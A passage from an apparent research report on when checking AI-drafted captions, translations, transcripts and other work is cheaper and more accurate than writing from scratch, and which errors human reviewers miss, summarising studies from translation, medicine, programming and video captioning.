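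Models could also mark doubtful sentences within a caption, so that annotators spend more time on those. But this would not help them find omissions, such as the boy missing from the beach caption, because the draft has no sentence about him to mark.

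## When is checking a draft cheaper than writing from scratch?

A draft saves time only if checking it, fixing it and sometimes throwing it away take less time than writing the text. On average, checking wins when:

V + pF + qW < W

- *W* is the time it takes to write the text from scratch.
- *V* is the time it takes to check a draft.
- *F* is the time it takes to fix one.
- *p* is the chance that a draft needs fixing (not the *p* from the section on rounds).
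- *q* is the chance that the person discards the draft and writes the text from scratch after all.

Suppose writing a caption takes 15 minutes, as it did for the untrained workers in CHAI's pilot, and checking one takes six. If people either accept a draft unchanged or discard it and write their own, the condition becomes 6 + 15q < 15, so checking saves time as long as they discard fewer than 60% of the drafts. If 60% of drafts need a five-minute fix, the limit falls to 40%.

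People spend time V checking every draft, good or bad. If checking takes nearly as long as writing, even perfect drafts save almost no time. A person who can check very quickly still saves time overall when most of the drafts are useless.

Recognising a hopeless draft early also helps. In the example without fixes, if people could reject a bad draft after one minute instead of six, they could discard up to 90% of drafts before writing from scratch became faster.

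The formula covers both direct editing and critique-and-revision. In direct editing, F is the time spent retyping the faulty words. In critique-and-revision, F is the time spent writing the critique, waiting for the model and reading the revision.

### Adding the errors that slip through

The formula treats a checked draft and a text written from scratch as equally good. To drop that assumption, let *c* be the average number of errors left in a checked draft, *s* the average number left in a text written from scratch, and *L* the cost of each one, in minutes. Checking wins when:

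V + pF + qW + cL < W + sL

In the caption example, if people fix 60% of drafts and discard 10%, checking takes 6 + 3 + 1.5 = 10.5 minutes per caption, compared with 15 for writing from scratch. But errors that remain can cancel out that saving. If a checked draft keeps 0.3 errors on average, a caption written from scratch has 0.1, and each error later takes up half an hour of somebody's time, the total time is 19.5 minutes for checking and 18 for writing. Under these assumptions, writing from scratch is faster overall once each error takes up more than 22.5 minutes.

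Checking a draft may be worthwhile even when it is slower than writing from scratch, if people make more mistakes when they write than they leave in a draft they check.

People can also check a draft faster by letting more errors through, so a study that measures only time can't show whether they were efficient or careless.

### Translators and their drafts

Translation has the longest record of comparisons between the two workflows, and the early results varied widely. *The Efficacy of Human Post-Editing for Language Translation* (Green, Heer and Manning, 2013) reviews a study in which post-editing took 7% less time than unaided translation on paper but 20% more on screen. At the software company Autodesk, post-editing cut the average time by 74%. Researchers at Adobe found savings of 22–51% on a small job, and noticed that some machine-translated sentences needed no editing while others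 needed a completely new translation. So p and q can vary a lot within a single document, and even when post-editing saves time on average, the draft can be a waste of time for many sentences.

Green and colleagues ran a more careful experiment with 48 professional translators, 16 each for Arabic, French and German. Each translated the same 27 English sentences from Wikipedia, some from scratch and some starting from Google Translate's version. Editing the draft was faster on average in all three languages, and crowdworkers ranked the edited translations higher. But six of the 16 German translators were faster without the draft. Keyboard and mouse records showed that translators with a draft typed less, and that their pauses were longer and took up more of the total time, presumably because they were reading and deciding.

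Language models have since produced a clearer time saving. In Merali's *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2024), 300 professional translators worked from English into Spanish, Hindi or Arabic. They took ten minutes per text without AI and 6.9 minutes with one of 13 language models, or 31% less. Quality was slightly higher with a model, but the difference could have been due to chance. Translators could use the model however they liked, so the saving didn't come only from checking drafts.

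The models helped slow translators most. Each tenfold increase in the computation used to train a model cut their time by another 21%, compared with 5% for fast translators. In terms of the formula, this may be because fast translators have a small W but may take almost as long as anyone else to compare a draft with the original.

If checking is now most of the work, software might speed it up by marking likely mistakes. *QE4PE* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 24 professionals who edited machine translations into Italian or Dutch. One group saw highlights based on the translation model's uncertainty, a second saw highlights from a trained error detector, and a third saw highlights based on what earlier translators had agreed needed changing. A fourth group saw no highlights.

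No kind of highlight made translators consistently faster, not even the kind based on human edits. Some said they ignored the highlights and checked every sentence because the highlights missed errors. Yet translators with highlights corrected 16–20% more of the serious errors that the researchers had planted, such as a reversed negation or a changed number. The highlights seem to have reduced c and left V much as it was. The study had nobody translate from scratch, so it can't show whether the drafts saved time.

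The effect of highlights also depended on the type of text. Two-thirds of the translators with highlights worked more slowly on biomedical abstracts than they did without highlights, some at half the speed. The same proportion worked faster on social media posts, some at three times the speed. Sarti and colleagues suspect that translators stop to look up highlighted medical terms but can quickly fix a clumsy phrase in a post.

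### The error rate at which a transcript stops helping

A draft with too many errors is worse than no draft. Gaur, Lasecki and colleagues (2016) looked for the point at which this happens in speech transcription in *The Effects of Automatic Speech Recognition Quality on Human Transcription Latency*. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, corrected automatic transcripts of varying accuracy. They did better with the automatic transcript than without it only when its word error rate was below 30%. The word error rate is the number of words a person would have to change, add or delete to correct the transcript, divided by the number of words in the correct version.

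A rough calculation helps to explain this limit, which may seem low because a transcript well above it can still have most of the words right. According to Gaur and colleagues, transcribing by hand can take more than five times the length of the recording. If a person can check a transcript by listening once while reading along, V is about a fifth of W, which leaves four-fifths of W for corrections. If errors in 30% of the words use up that time, correcting one word takes as long as transcribing about 2.7 words from scratch. This is believable, because the person has to stop the recording, find the place in the text, replace the word and start listening again.

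Gaur and colleagues also warn that transcribers may not realise when a draft is too inaccurate to be useful, and may keep correcting it when they should delete it and start again. Software could make that decision for them. *Optimizing Computer-Assisted Transcription Quality with Iterative User Interfaces* (2016) compared ordinary editing of automatic transcripts with an interface for retyping them. Quality was similar on average, but retyping was better when the automatic transcript had relatively many errors.

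Speech recognition has improved greatly since 2016, so a clear recording today should produce a draft well under the limit. The limit would differ for other tasks because it depends on how long each correction takes.

An error-free draft can also be useless if it isn't what the writer wanted to say. Writers in earlier studies kept very little machine-drafted text, as Padmakumar and He note in *Machine-in-the-Loop Rewriting for Creative Image Captioning*. Padmakumar and He had people write their own creative captions and ask a model to rewrite only the phrases they marked. Judges preferred these captions to unaided ones in 57 of 100 cases, which is close enough to half that it could be chance. Factual captioning mostly avoids this problem because the specification settles what the text should say before the model drafts it.

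### Checking against a hundred-page document

In transcription, a person can check the draft against the source in one pass. Checking is much harder when the source is long and the relevant facts are scattered across it. For example, a clinical trial's protocol, which sets out how the trial will run, can be more than 100 pages long, and the coordinators who manage the trial have to extract information from all over it.

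In *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency* (Babaeipour, Charest and Wright, 2026), 13 coordinators each extracted information from two protocols into spreadsheets. They started with a blank spreadsheet for one protocol and corrected a spreadsheet filled in by an AI system for the other. Checking and correcting the AI's version took a median of 90 minutes, 40% less than the 150 minutes it took to fill in a blank one. The mean time was 28% lower, at 121 minutes compared with 168.

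The accuracy scores are more informative than the times. The table shows these scores for the AI system's drafts and the coordinators' work, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Type of information | Draft alone | Draft after checking | From scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adverse events | 78 | 76 | 46 |
| General information | 76 | 80 | 74 |
| Who can join the trial | 78 | 94 | 97 |
| Treatments | 69 | 67 | 56 |
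| Site requirements | 46 | 50 | 49 |
| Schedule of visits | 71 | 69 | 66 |

The coordinators' checking substantially improved the drafts only on the rules about who can join the trial. It made hardly any difference in the other five categories, though the drafts had plenty of room for improvement. The small changes in those categories mean little, since the draft scores cover 22 or 23 protocols and the scores after checking come from only five to 11 tasks each. A protocol usually lists the rules for joining, so people can compare them with the draft line by line. Details about adverse events are scattered over many sections, so finding what the draft left out means searching most of the document. The coordinators probably saved some of their time by not doing that search.

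They still did better with a draft than from scratch, especially on adverse events. Without a draft, they often left difficult fields blank. The extended formula allows for this result. Their checking left many errors, but c was still lower than s.

These results have several caveats. The coordinators reported their own times, and Babaeipour and colleagues work for the company that built the system. A language model marked the answers against a reference that other models had helped write, which may have favoured model-written text. The trial used drafts from an older version of the system, which scored 70% on average, compared with 88% for a newer version.

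### Drafts that lower the quality

Starting from a draft can make the final text worse. Mack, Cutrell and colleagues (2021), in *Designing Tools for High-Quality Alt Text Authoring*, studied people who write image descriptions for blind readers. Their descriptions were significantly worse when they started from an automatic description than from an empty box. A likely reason is that a short, bland description looks finished, so the writer doesn't consider what else a blind reader might want to know. The effort of checking the source can't explain the result, because looking at an image takes only a second.

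In *An Exploration of Post-Editing Effectiveness in Text Summarization*, Lai, Smith-Renner and colleagues (2022) had 72 people summarise news articles and Reddit posts, either by hand or by editing a model's summary. Editing helped when people didn't know much about the subject, but not when the model's summary contained false information. People who know little about a subject have the most to gain from a draft, but they are also less likely to notice that it is wrong.

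### Reviewing a day's work

Most of these tasks take minutes. *GDPval*, a benchmark from OpenAI (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), estimated the saving on much longer ones. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience contributed tasks from 44 occupations, such as preparing a spreadsheet, a legal document or a set of slides. For the 220 tasks used in the estimate, an expert took an average of 404 minutes to do the work and 109 minutes to review a model's attempt.

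In the simplest version of the estimate, the expert reviews one attempt and, if it isn't good enough, does the whole task from scratch. This is the break-even formula without fixes, plus a few minutes for the model to work. Reviewing takes 27% as long as doing the task, so the expert has to accept at least 27% of attempts to break even. Patwardhan and colleagues counted an attempt as good enough if graders preferred it to a human expert's work. The table shows how many times faster than an unaided expert each method would be.

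| Model | Attempts good enough | No review | Review one attempt, then redo | Keep reviewing new attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327 | 0.87 | 0.46 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161 | 1.08 | 1.28 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90 | 1.12 | 1.39 |

Review removes almost all of the saving shown in the "no review" column, which is the sort of figure that appears in headlines. With GPT-5, reviewing one attempt saves an expert 44 minutes out of 404 and about 15% of the cost. With GPT-4o, it takes longer than working from scratch, and asking for more attempts loses more time because the expert spends another 109 minutes on each one.

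The last column assumes that every new attempt has the same chance of success. A model that fails a task once will probably fail it again, so the real saving could be smaller. Patwardhan and colleagues point out that it could also be larger, because experts can improve their instructions after a failure and get faster at reviewing.

The standard for acceptance matters even more. When other experts looked at GPT-5's losing attempts, they most often judged the work acceptable but not as good as the human version. They rated only about 29% of the losing attempts bad or catastrophic. If an expert redid only those, q would be about 18% instead of 61%, and the average task would take roughly 185 minutes, less than half the time it would take unaided. Fixing an attempt instead of replacing it would also save time, and the estimate doesn't allow for that either.

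On the other hand, the estimate leaves out mistakes that reviewers miss. The experts called about 3% of the losing attempts catastrophic, which is nearly 2% of all attempts. Suppose reviewers miss one in ten of these, and experts working alone never make such mistakes. About one task in 550 would then be delivered with a catastrophic error, and the 44-minute saving would disappear if each of those errors did more harm than losing about 400 hours of work. That much harm seems unlikely from a spreadsheet error but is easy to imagine from a wrong diagnosis.

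GPT-5 is now an old model, and an expert would accept more of a better model's work. But if reviewing still takes 109 minutes, even perfect attempts would make the expert only 3.7 times faster. Any further speedup would require a shorter review.

### Programmers who know their own code

The best-known case of AI making people slower comes from programming. In early 2025, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, ran a trial with 16 experienced developers who worked on open-source projects they knew well. For each of 246 tasks, METR decided at random whether the developer could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use it. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20%.

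The developers' knowledge made them good at judging the AI's code, but it also made W small, because they often knew what to change before they asked the AI. They accepted fewer than half of its suggestions, so they spent a lot of time reading code they then threw away.

METR started a second trial later in 2025, with newer tools, and published an update in February 2026. Developers from the first trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took 4% less, but both margins of error included zero. METR thought the true savings were probably larger, because many developers kept tasks out of the trial that they were no longer willing to do without AI. The original slowdown therefore applies to the tools of early 2025. W is also getting harder to measure, because fewer people are willing to work from scratch for the sake of a comparison.

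The developers misjudged their own speed, which is a good reason to time the work with a clock. Their error also casts some doubt on the clinical coordinators' times, although reporting how long a task took is easier than guessing how long it would have taken with a different method.

### What stronger models change

A stronger model should reduce p and q, because fewer of its drafts need fixing or replacing. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) measured how stronger models affect the time people take to do a task. More than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did tasks that took 26 minutes on average, either alone or with one of 13 models. The time per task fell by about 8% for each year of progress in the models.

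On analysis and writing tasks, however, graders gave people working alone an average of 3.5 out of 7 for quality and people with AI about 4.3, whether the model was weak or strong. The models' own unedited answers scored from about 3.5 for the weakest to more than 6 for the strongest. So people improved the weak models' work, but with the strongest models they handed in worse work than the model could produce by itself.

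In the formula's terms, these people spent F to raise c. They would have saved time and got a better grade by submitting the model's answer unchanged. Merali concludes that people pull the work towards their own level. Many of them may also never have seen the model's best answer. They used a chat window, chose how much help to ask for, and may have asked only about parts of the task.

A checker who knows less than the model can make a good draft worse. Critique-and-revision may offer some protection, because the person has to name a specific fault and can't rewrite the text to their own taste. CHAI's annotators also have a specification for deciding what counts as a fault. But no study has tested whether critiques prevent this kind of damage.

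### Which tasks favour checking

Four conditions explain most of these results: how good the draft is, how much work it takes to consult the source, how much the checker knows, and how local the errors are. An error is local if a person can find and fix it by looking at one part of the draft and one part of the source. For example, a wrong word in a transcript is local, but a missing safety rule in a trial protocol is not.

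CHAI's captions do well on all four. The drafts start from expert labels, the annotators know the vocabulary, and most errors concern one detail. Most importantly, each clip lasts only a few seconds, so replaying it to settle a doubt takes little time. By contrast, properly checking a one-page description of an hour-long film would take at least an hour, while watching the film and writing the page from scratch might take only 80 minutes. Even a perfect draft would then save at most a quarter of the time.

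The conditions can also conflict, as they did for METR's developers, so measuring is safer than guessing. A team could take 60 items, randomly assign half to each workflow, time the work, and have someone who doesn't know which workflow produced each item count the remaining errors. This would take a few days and give rough values for everything in the formula except L, the loss from an error, which depends on who uses the text and for what.

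## Which errors do reviewers miss in a fluent draft?

Reviewers usually catch errors that they can find by comparing one detail of the draft with the source. They are much worse at catching errors that take special knowledge to recognise, and they often accept plausible suggestions that they wouldn't have made themselves. The evidence that omissions are especially hard to notice comes mainly from AI reviewers rather than people.

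An annotator might approve a wrong draft because of anchoring, over-reliance on the model or the effort of disagreeing. In the beach example, the draft has the woman waving with her right hand. An anchored annotator reads "right hand", watches the clip, sees a hand waving and takes it for the right one. An over-reliant annotator trusts the model, perhaps because its last 50 captions were accurate, and barely checks this one. An annotator who suspects that the camera moved instead of zooming may still approve the draft, because approving takes one click, while objecting means replaying the clip and writing a sentence.

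Overtrust in AI, anchoring and fatigue need different remedies. An annotator who distrusts AI can still be anchored by its draft, and one who notices an error can still be too tired to report it. Most experiments measure a mixture of the three.

### How strongly suggestions influence people

A visible suggestion can have a very large effect. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had 410 crowdworkers label excerpts from community discussions. The main experiment used 200 excerpts from conversations in New York about health and vaccination, with 20 possible labels, such as "not wanting to get the virus". Five people labelled each excerpt. Some worked unaided, while others saw GPT-4's suggestions as a line of text, as the same line with a note that it came from AI, or as highlighted options.

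The researchers counted a label if at least three of the five people in a group chose it. Groups that saw GPT-4's labels chose 81–87% of them, depending on the form, compared with 40% for groups that didn't see them. All five people agreed on 28–38% of GPT-4's labels when they saw them and 8% when they didn't.

This looks more like anchoring than trust in AI, because the suggestions had a similar effect whether or not the interface mentioned AI. People may still have trusted the suggestions because they assumed somebody competent had made them.

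The task was subjective, so the study can't show how many errors people accepted. In some cases, GPT-4 may have noticed something that they would have overlooked. But the suggestions changed what a researcher would conclude from the data. Unaided groups identified four excerpts in which speakers based their vaccine decisions on data, while groups that saw the suggestions as text identified 19. The suggestions didn't save time, although people who saw them also had to answer an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were.

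Approved suggestions can also make a model look better than it is. Schroeder and colleagues measured GPT-4's F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1. It was 0.47 against labels from people who worked unaided and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen GPT-4's suggestions. The same could happen with any test whose answer key consists of approved drafts, including CHAI's captions, though CHAI's trained annotators may be harder to influence than crowdworkers. In the video-labelling trial by Gutiérrez and colleagues, suggestions also made people's work more uniform.

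### Trust in the machine

Experience partly protects reviewers against wrong suggestions, but not enough. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating supposedly from a new AI product. To build trust, the first 10 suggestions were all right. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong.

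| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of the ratings wrong when the suggested rating was incorrect. Trust may not have been the only cause, since a suggested rating can also anchor a radiologist's judgment.

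People seem to rely on AI more when its output is harder to check, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education. It also reports that showing clinicians the reasons for an AI recommendation doesn't reliably help and sometimes increases their trust in a wrong one. The same problems could affect reviewers of long or technical drafts, who are less able to check the text and have more reason to defer to it.

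*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) compared several possible influences on reviewers in a much larger experiment. In it, 2,784 crowdworkers checked greenhouse gas figures against tables from company reports. Each screen gave a figure "according to the AI" and asked whether it was correct, but the researchers had prepared the figures by hand to control the errors. Every participant saw ten tables, with one figure to check for each. The first three figures were either all right or all wrong, and the researchers scored only the other seven, four of which were wrong.

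The first three figures made no clear difference to how people judged the rest. Three correct suggestions may be too few to build much trust, or people's views of AI may be hard to change in a few minutes. Among participants who had answered a survey about AI a week earlier, those who liked AI more missed more errors. Sceptics rejected more correct figures but were more accurate overall. Beck and colleagues couldn't randomly assign people's attitudes, so something else about the sceptics may explain the difference. If attitude is the cause, AI companies that use their own enthusiastic staff as reviewers will probably miss more errors.

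### When disagreeing takes work

Beck and colleagues also tested the effect of effort. Half of the participants only had to mark figures as wrong. The other half also had to enter the correct figures, and they marked fewer as wrong.

These people missed more errors, which the paper's abstract emphasises, but they also rejected fewer correct figures. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%, and the difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for people's characteristics and the time they took. So the extra work made people more reluctant to reject figures, whether the figures were right or wrong.

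This matters for critique-and-revision because annotators always have to provide the fix. They may let some errors pass to avoid the work, and the temptation is probably greater when the fix is a sentence instead of a number. The temptation may also grow as people tire, which could be one reason the quality of free-text feedback fell late in the trial by Shahriari and colleagues. But having to state the fix may discourage false objections, which is valuable because inaccurate critiques did more damage than incomplete ones when Cen and colleagues trained models on them.

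The type of error mattered much more than the extra work. People caught 82% of the suggested figures that contained a typing mistake or a made-up number, and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of those that broke the definitions in the instructions. The definitions were on the screen throughout, so people evidently struggled to apply them. Untrained caption writers who confuse a zoom with a moving camera have a similar problem. CHAI's months-long training targets such errors, which extra care alone won't fix.

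### Doctors checking replies to patients

Trained professionals also miss serious errors in fluent text. Biro and colleagues (2025) gave primary care physicians AI-drafted replies to patients' messages and checked whether they removed the errors before sending the replies. The study had 20 physicians and 18 messages, and four of the drafts contained errors, according to PCMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Most of the physicians missed critical mistakes, the trade magazine Medical Economics reported.

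*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), which studies AI-written medical notes and reviews research on human readers, reports that physicians caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors. They caught omissions and factual errors at about the same rate. With 20 physicians and four flawed drafts, there were at most 80 chances to catch an error, so a moderate difference between the two rates could easily have gone undetected.

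The physicians were working in a simulation, and doctors seem more selective in practice. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in live pilots used few of the AI drafts and edited nearly all of those before sending them. Editing a draft doesn't necessarily mean checking its facts, though, since a doctor may only shorten the reply or make it friendlier.

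### Are omissions harder to notice?

There is good reason to expect omissions to be harder to catch than false statements. A false statement gives the reader something to check, but nothing in the beach caption points to the missing boy. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a paper on legal AI, argues that the only way to find what a draft has left out is to redo the work the tool was supposed to do.

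AI reviewers have trouble spotting omissions. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had several AI systems review them. The best system caught 71 errors, and together the systems caught 93. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions.

Fox and colleagues tested this more directly with notes of medical consultations. They made pairs of notes that differed by one fact and had language models score each note against the transcript. When the flawed note contained an added or altered fact, the models correctly scored it lower in 79–94% of pairs, depending on the instructions. When a fact was missing, they did so in 50–63% of pairs; guessing would give 50%.

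The evidence for people is weaker. Physicians in Biro and colleagues' study did about equally badly on both types of error. In the trial-protocol study from the previous section, coordinators seemed to overlook scattered details, but that study didn't compare omissions with false statements. Clinicians can notice omissions when they look for them. In one study cited by *OmitEHR* (2026), they flagged 46 omissions and five invented statements in 147 AI summaries of medical records. We can't tell which type they missed more often, because nobody knows how many of each the summaries contained.

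Searching the source again for omissions takes a reviewer much less time with a five-second clip than with a legal case, so missed omissions are a much greater concern for long sources than for CHAI's short clips.

CHAI's annotators could still miss an omission when related information appears elsewhere. Fox and colleagues sometimes deleted the main statement of a fact from a note but left another mention of it. AI reviewers did no better than chance on these notes, and Fox and colleagues found no published figures for human reviewers. CHAI's captions overlap in a similar way. If the subject caption describes the boy on the beach but the motion caption doesn't say that he runs, an annotator who has already read about him may not notice the omission.

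### Reading the whole caption or one part at a time

CaptionBench, a comparison of captioning models by Khedia and colleagues, offers some evidence that people find more errors when they review a caption in parts. Six models captioned 196 clips with a median length of ten seconds. Each model wrote an overview of the clip and a timeline, which split the clip into about four windows and described the camera and the scene separately in each. One of 21 annotators reviewed each caption, judging the overview as a whole and the timeline window by window, with the same list of errors for both.

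The table shows the percentage of 1,144 captions in which annotators recorded each type of error.

| Error | Overview | Window by window | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera or shot | 2.7% | 12.8% | 4.7 |
| Order or timing | 0.3% | 1.0% | 2.8 |
| Unsupported inference | 2.4% | 4.9% | 2.1 |
| Important omission | 11.5% | 17.9% | 1.6 |
| Factual error | 23.3% | 33.9% | 1.5 |

Camera errors increased much more than the other types, and they stayed 4.5 to 5.5 times as common in the window-by-window reading when the researchers analysed the data in other ways. Khedia and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that the timeline has a camera field, so the model has to make a claim that could be wrong, whereas an overview may not mention the camera. The other is that people who read a whole paragraph may accept an error that doesn't disturb their general impression. The researchers think the camera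 field explains the larger increase in camera errors, and the smaller reading units explain the increase in every type. They suggest adding an explicit question about the camera to the overview to separate the two explanations.

Length is another possible cause. The timeline typically had 224 words, while the median overview had 64 to 95, depending on the model. A model has about three times as many chances to make a mistake in a text about three times as long. Every ratio in the table except the one for camera errors is below three, so people may have been just as observant in both readings. A better test would use the same text for both groups, giving it to one in full and to the other in pieces.

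Omissions increased by about as much as factual errors did. If reading a whole paragraph mainly hid omissions, they would probably have increased more than factual errors, though the difference in length makes this hard to interpret too.

The study also can't show how many errors people missed in both readings, because nobody independently annotated the captions a second time. Annotators recorded error types only for text they rejected, so all the rates are minimums. Khedia and colleagues tried using Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K3 to find errors that reviewers had missed, but the models often disagreed, and each found the fewest faults in captions from its own family. The researchers all work for Deccan AI, a data company with a commercial interest in showing that detailed human correction is worth paying for.

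### An error that survived its own correction

A mistake can remain in a draft even after reviewers notice it if they edit as lightly as CaptionBench's annotators, who kept a median of 93.5% of the words in the overviews they corrected.

This appears to have happened in one of the paper's examples. The clip shows small dark balls moving on a white surface. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that they rolled towards the foreground while the camera panned (turned) right. According to Khedia and colleagues, the camera moved forward. The annotator recorded a camera error and changed "towards the foreground" to "towards the background", but deleted only "right" from the description of the camera movement. The corrected caption therefore still describes the camera as panning. The quality-control reviewer upheld the rejection without changes.

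If Khedia and colleagues are right about the shot, the annotator knew the camera description was wrong and still left most of it in. Critique-and-revision might have prevented this. To write a constructive critique, the annotator would have had to say what the camera did, and "the camera moves forward; it does not pan" is hard to reconcile with a caption in which it pans. One example can't show that critiques are generally better at preventing such errors.

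### Which remedies work?

Controlled experiments have tested two of the remedies below. Software that flags omissions helped, but a bonus for accuracy didn't. Another experiment provides indirect evidence on a third remedy, making reviewers choose a label. The others are plausible, but the studies described here didn't test them.

Judging before seeing the draft is the most direct way to prevent anchoring. An annotator could watch the clip and note the people, actions and camera movement before opening the caption. The unaided groups in Schroeder and colleagues' experiment show that people's own judgements can differ greatly from a model's, so there is an independent view to protect. But nobody in that experiment made a judgement first and then saw the suggestions, so it can't show whether people would stick to their own view. CHAI's labelling stage already applies the idea to some properties.

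A list made in advance could also help with omissions, because it gives the annotator something to look for in the caption. Fox and colleagues tested this approach with AI reviewers. Their best ordinary method caught 8% of notes with omissions. A system that first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note caught 25%, with fewer false alarms. It still missed three quarters of the notes with omissions, and they didn't try the method with people.

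Reading in small units looks promising in CaptionBench, especially for catching camera errors, but CaptionBench doesn't isolate its effect. CHAI already does something similar by splitting the description into five captions. Its camera caption requires annotators to check the camera explicitly, an advantage it shares with CaptionBench's camera field.

*Project KALEIDOSCOPE* (Tan, Jaggi and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for evaluating AI applications, developed at Singapore's government technology agency. Reviewers see an AI judge's suggested label and the relevant text, but they have to select a label themselves instead of clicking "approve". Eight people tried the tool in a three-week pilot and reviewed about 40 outputs. The researchers asked them about usability and didn't compare the method with ordinary approval, so the pilot can't show whether it reduces over-reliance on the AI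 judge.

Schroeder and colleagues' results suggest that making people select labels themselves may help only a little if the suggested labels are still on the screen. When GPT-4's suggestions appeared as text, people had to select the labels themselves, as in Kaleidoscope. When the suggestions appeared as highlights, the interface had already marked them. The groups' majority choices matched GPT-4's at least 81% of the time in both cases, although unanimous agreement was most common with highlights.

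*CARE* (2026) tested software that flags information in a medical record that may be missing from its summary. Three clinicians reviewed some summaries with the flags and others without, assigned at random, and all three covered more of the omissions with the flags. The software flagged 57% of the omissions, and the clinicians found another 22% themselves. Fox and colleagues report that clinicians in the study found about half of the omissions when they read the summaries alongside the source.

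The 57% includes omissions that the software flagged even if the clinician ignored the flag, so it probably overstates how many errors people would correct. But all three clinicians highlighted more omissions themselves when they had the flags. This result and the translation study in the previous section, where highlights helped people correct more of the serious planted errors, are decent evidence that marking suspicious places helps. The main risk is that people stop checking the unmarked text.

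Beck and colleagues propose having one group decide whether a suggestion is wrong and another group fix it, so that reviewers don't create extra work for themselves by objecting. They didn't test this. It would suit short labels better than captions, because in critique-and-revision the person who spots an error usually knows the correct version, and another person would have to watch the clip again to find out.

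Beck and colleagues told half of their participants that the most accurate 10% would receive a bonus of £0.75 on top of £1.95. The offer made no meaningful difference to accuracy. The researchers suggest that the bonus may have been too small or too hard to win, or that people were already doing their best on a difficult task. In that case, more money wouldn't have helped them apply definitions they didn't understand.

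CHAI's bonuses might work better, because they reward reviewers for valid corrections and don't make annotators compete with hundreds of strangers for a prize. But Cen and colleagues report no comparison with flat pay.

Beck and colleagues propose planting known errors throughout a task as tests and adapting the work to the results. Planted errors might keep people alert, but these studies used them only to measure performance.

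They are useful as a measurement even if they don't change anyone's behaviour. If an annotator catches a share *d* of the planted errors and also corrects *k* real ones, the number of real errors left is roughly:

k(1 − d)/d

An annotator who catches 82% of planted errors and corrects 40 real ones has probably missed about nine real errors. This estimate holds only if the planted errors are as hard to catch as the real ones. Beck and colleagues' participants caught 82% of typing mistakes and made-up numbers but only 31% of figures that broke the definitions. At 31%, an annotator who corrected 40 real errors would have missed about 89. Planting only spelling mistakes in a captioning project would therefore reveal almost nothing about how often annotators confuse a zoom with a moving camera.

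## Does the method work beyond captioning?

Captioning suits critique-and-revision unusually well. In the beach example, the annotator can watch the entire five-second clip and replay it at any time. The errors are local, since the wrong hand is one word in the draft and one moment in the clip. The annotator can explain each fix in a sentence. A person can also see which hand the woman waves with, even though the model got it wrong.

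The table gives a rough idea of how far other outputs meet these four conditions.

| Output | Source short and in full view | Errors local | Fix fits in a sentence | People see what the model got wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caption of a short clip | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Yes, with training |
| Long document | No | Wrong facts are, omissions aren't | Usually | Usually, given time |
| Short program | Yes | Often | Often | Sometimes |
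| Large software project | No | Often not | Sometimes | Sometimes |
| Record of an agent's actions | Only if the record is complete | Often not | Sometimes | Sometimes |
| Research result | Varies | One wrong step can spoil everything after it | Yes, once someone finds the step | Less and less often |

A team can often handle a long source, scattered errors or complicated fixes by spending more time or using better tools. A checker who can't recognize the model's errors is a much harder problem, because that person may study the whole source and still approve them.

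### Finding faults in longer texts

People can usually recognise an error in a long document once they see it, but they may never find it. The coordinators who checked drafts against clinical-trial protocols, for example, seemed to overlook details scattered over many sections. A model that suggests critiques could help people find such errors.

Saunders and colleagues tested this on summaries that each covered one aspect of a story or article, such as its setting. The source texts were about 1,500 to 2,900 words long. For each topic, the researchers used one summary written by a model, one written honestly by a person, and one in which the same person had deliberately hidden a flaw. Six people then looked for faults, two per summary. One of each pair worked without help, and the other saw up to eight critiques written by a model and could adopt any of them with a click and edit them.

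| | Without model critiques | With model critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Found the hidden flaw | 27% | 45% |
| Valid critiques per misleading summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Share of critiques that were valid | 73% | 71% |
| Found any fault in the model's summary | 54% | 78% |
| Average rating of the model's summary, out of 7 | 5.6 | 4.9 |

The model's help raised recall and left precision almost unchanged. Most of the model's critiques pointed out something missing from the summary. But people who had help still missed more than half of the hidden flaws, and they took slightly longer because they wrote more critiques.

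The models were also better at predicting whether a summary was flawed than at writing a critique that identified the flaw, and Saunders and colleagues found no clear sign that this gap was smaller in larger models. The gap may be different in models built since 2022, but anyone who relies on a model's critiques still sees only the faults that the model can explain and does explain.

Another option for much longer texts is to divide the work. OpenAI describes an earlier project in which people judged summaries of whole books with the help of chapter summaries, which was much easier than reading the books. People then have only a short text to check each summary against, but anyone who relies on the chapter summaries can't notice what those leave out.

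### Bugs in short programs

Code is a harder test, because an experienced programmer can miss a bug even in a program that takes only a minute to read. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a version of GPT-4 called CriticGPT to write critiques of code.

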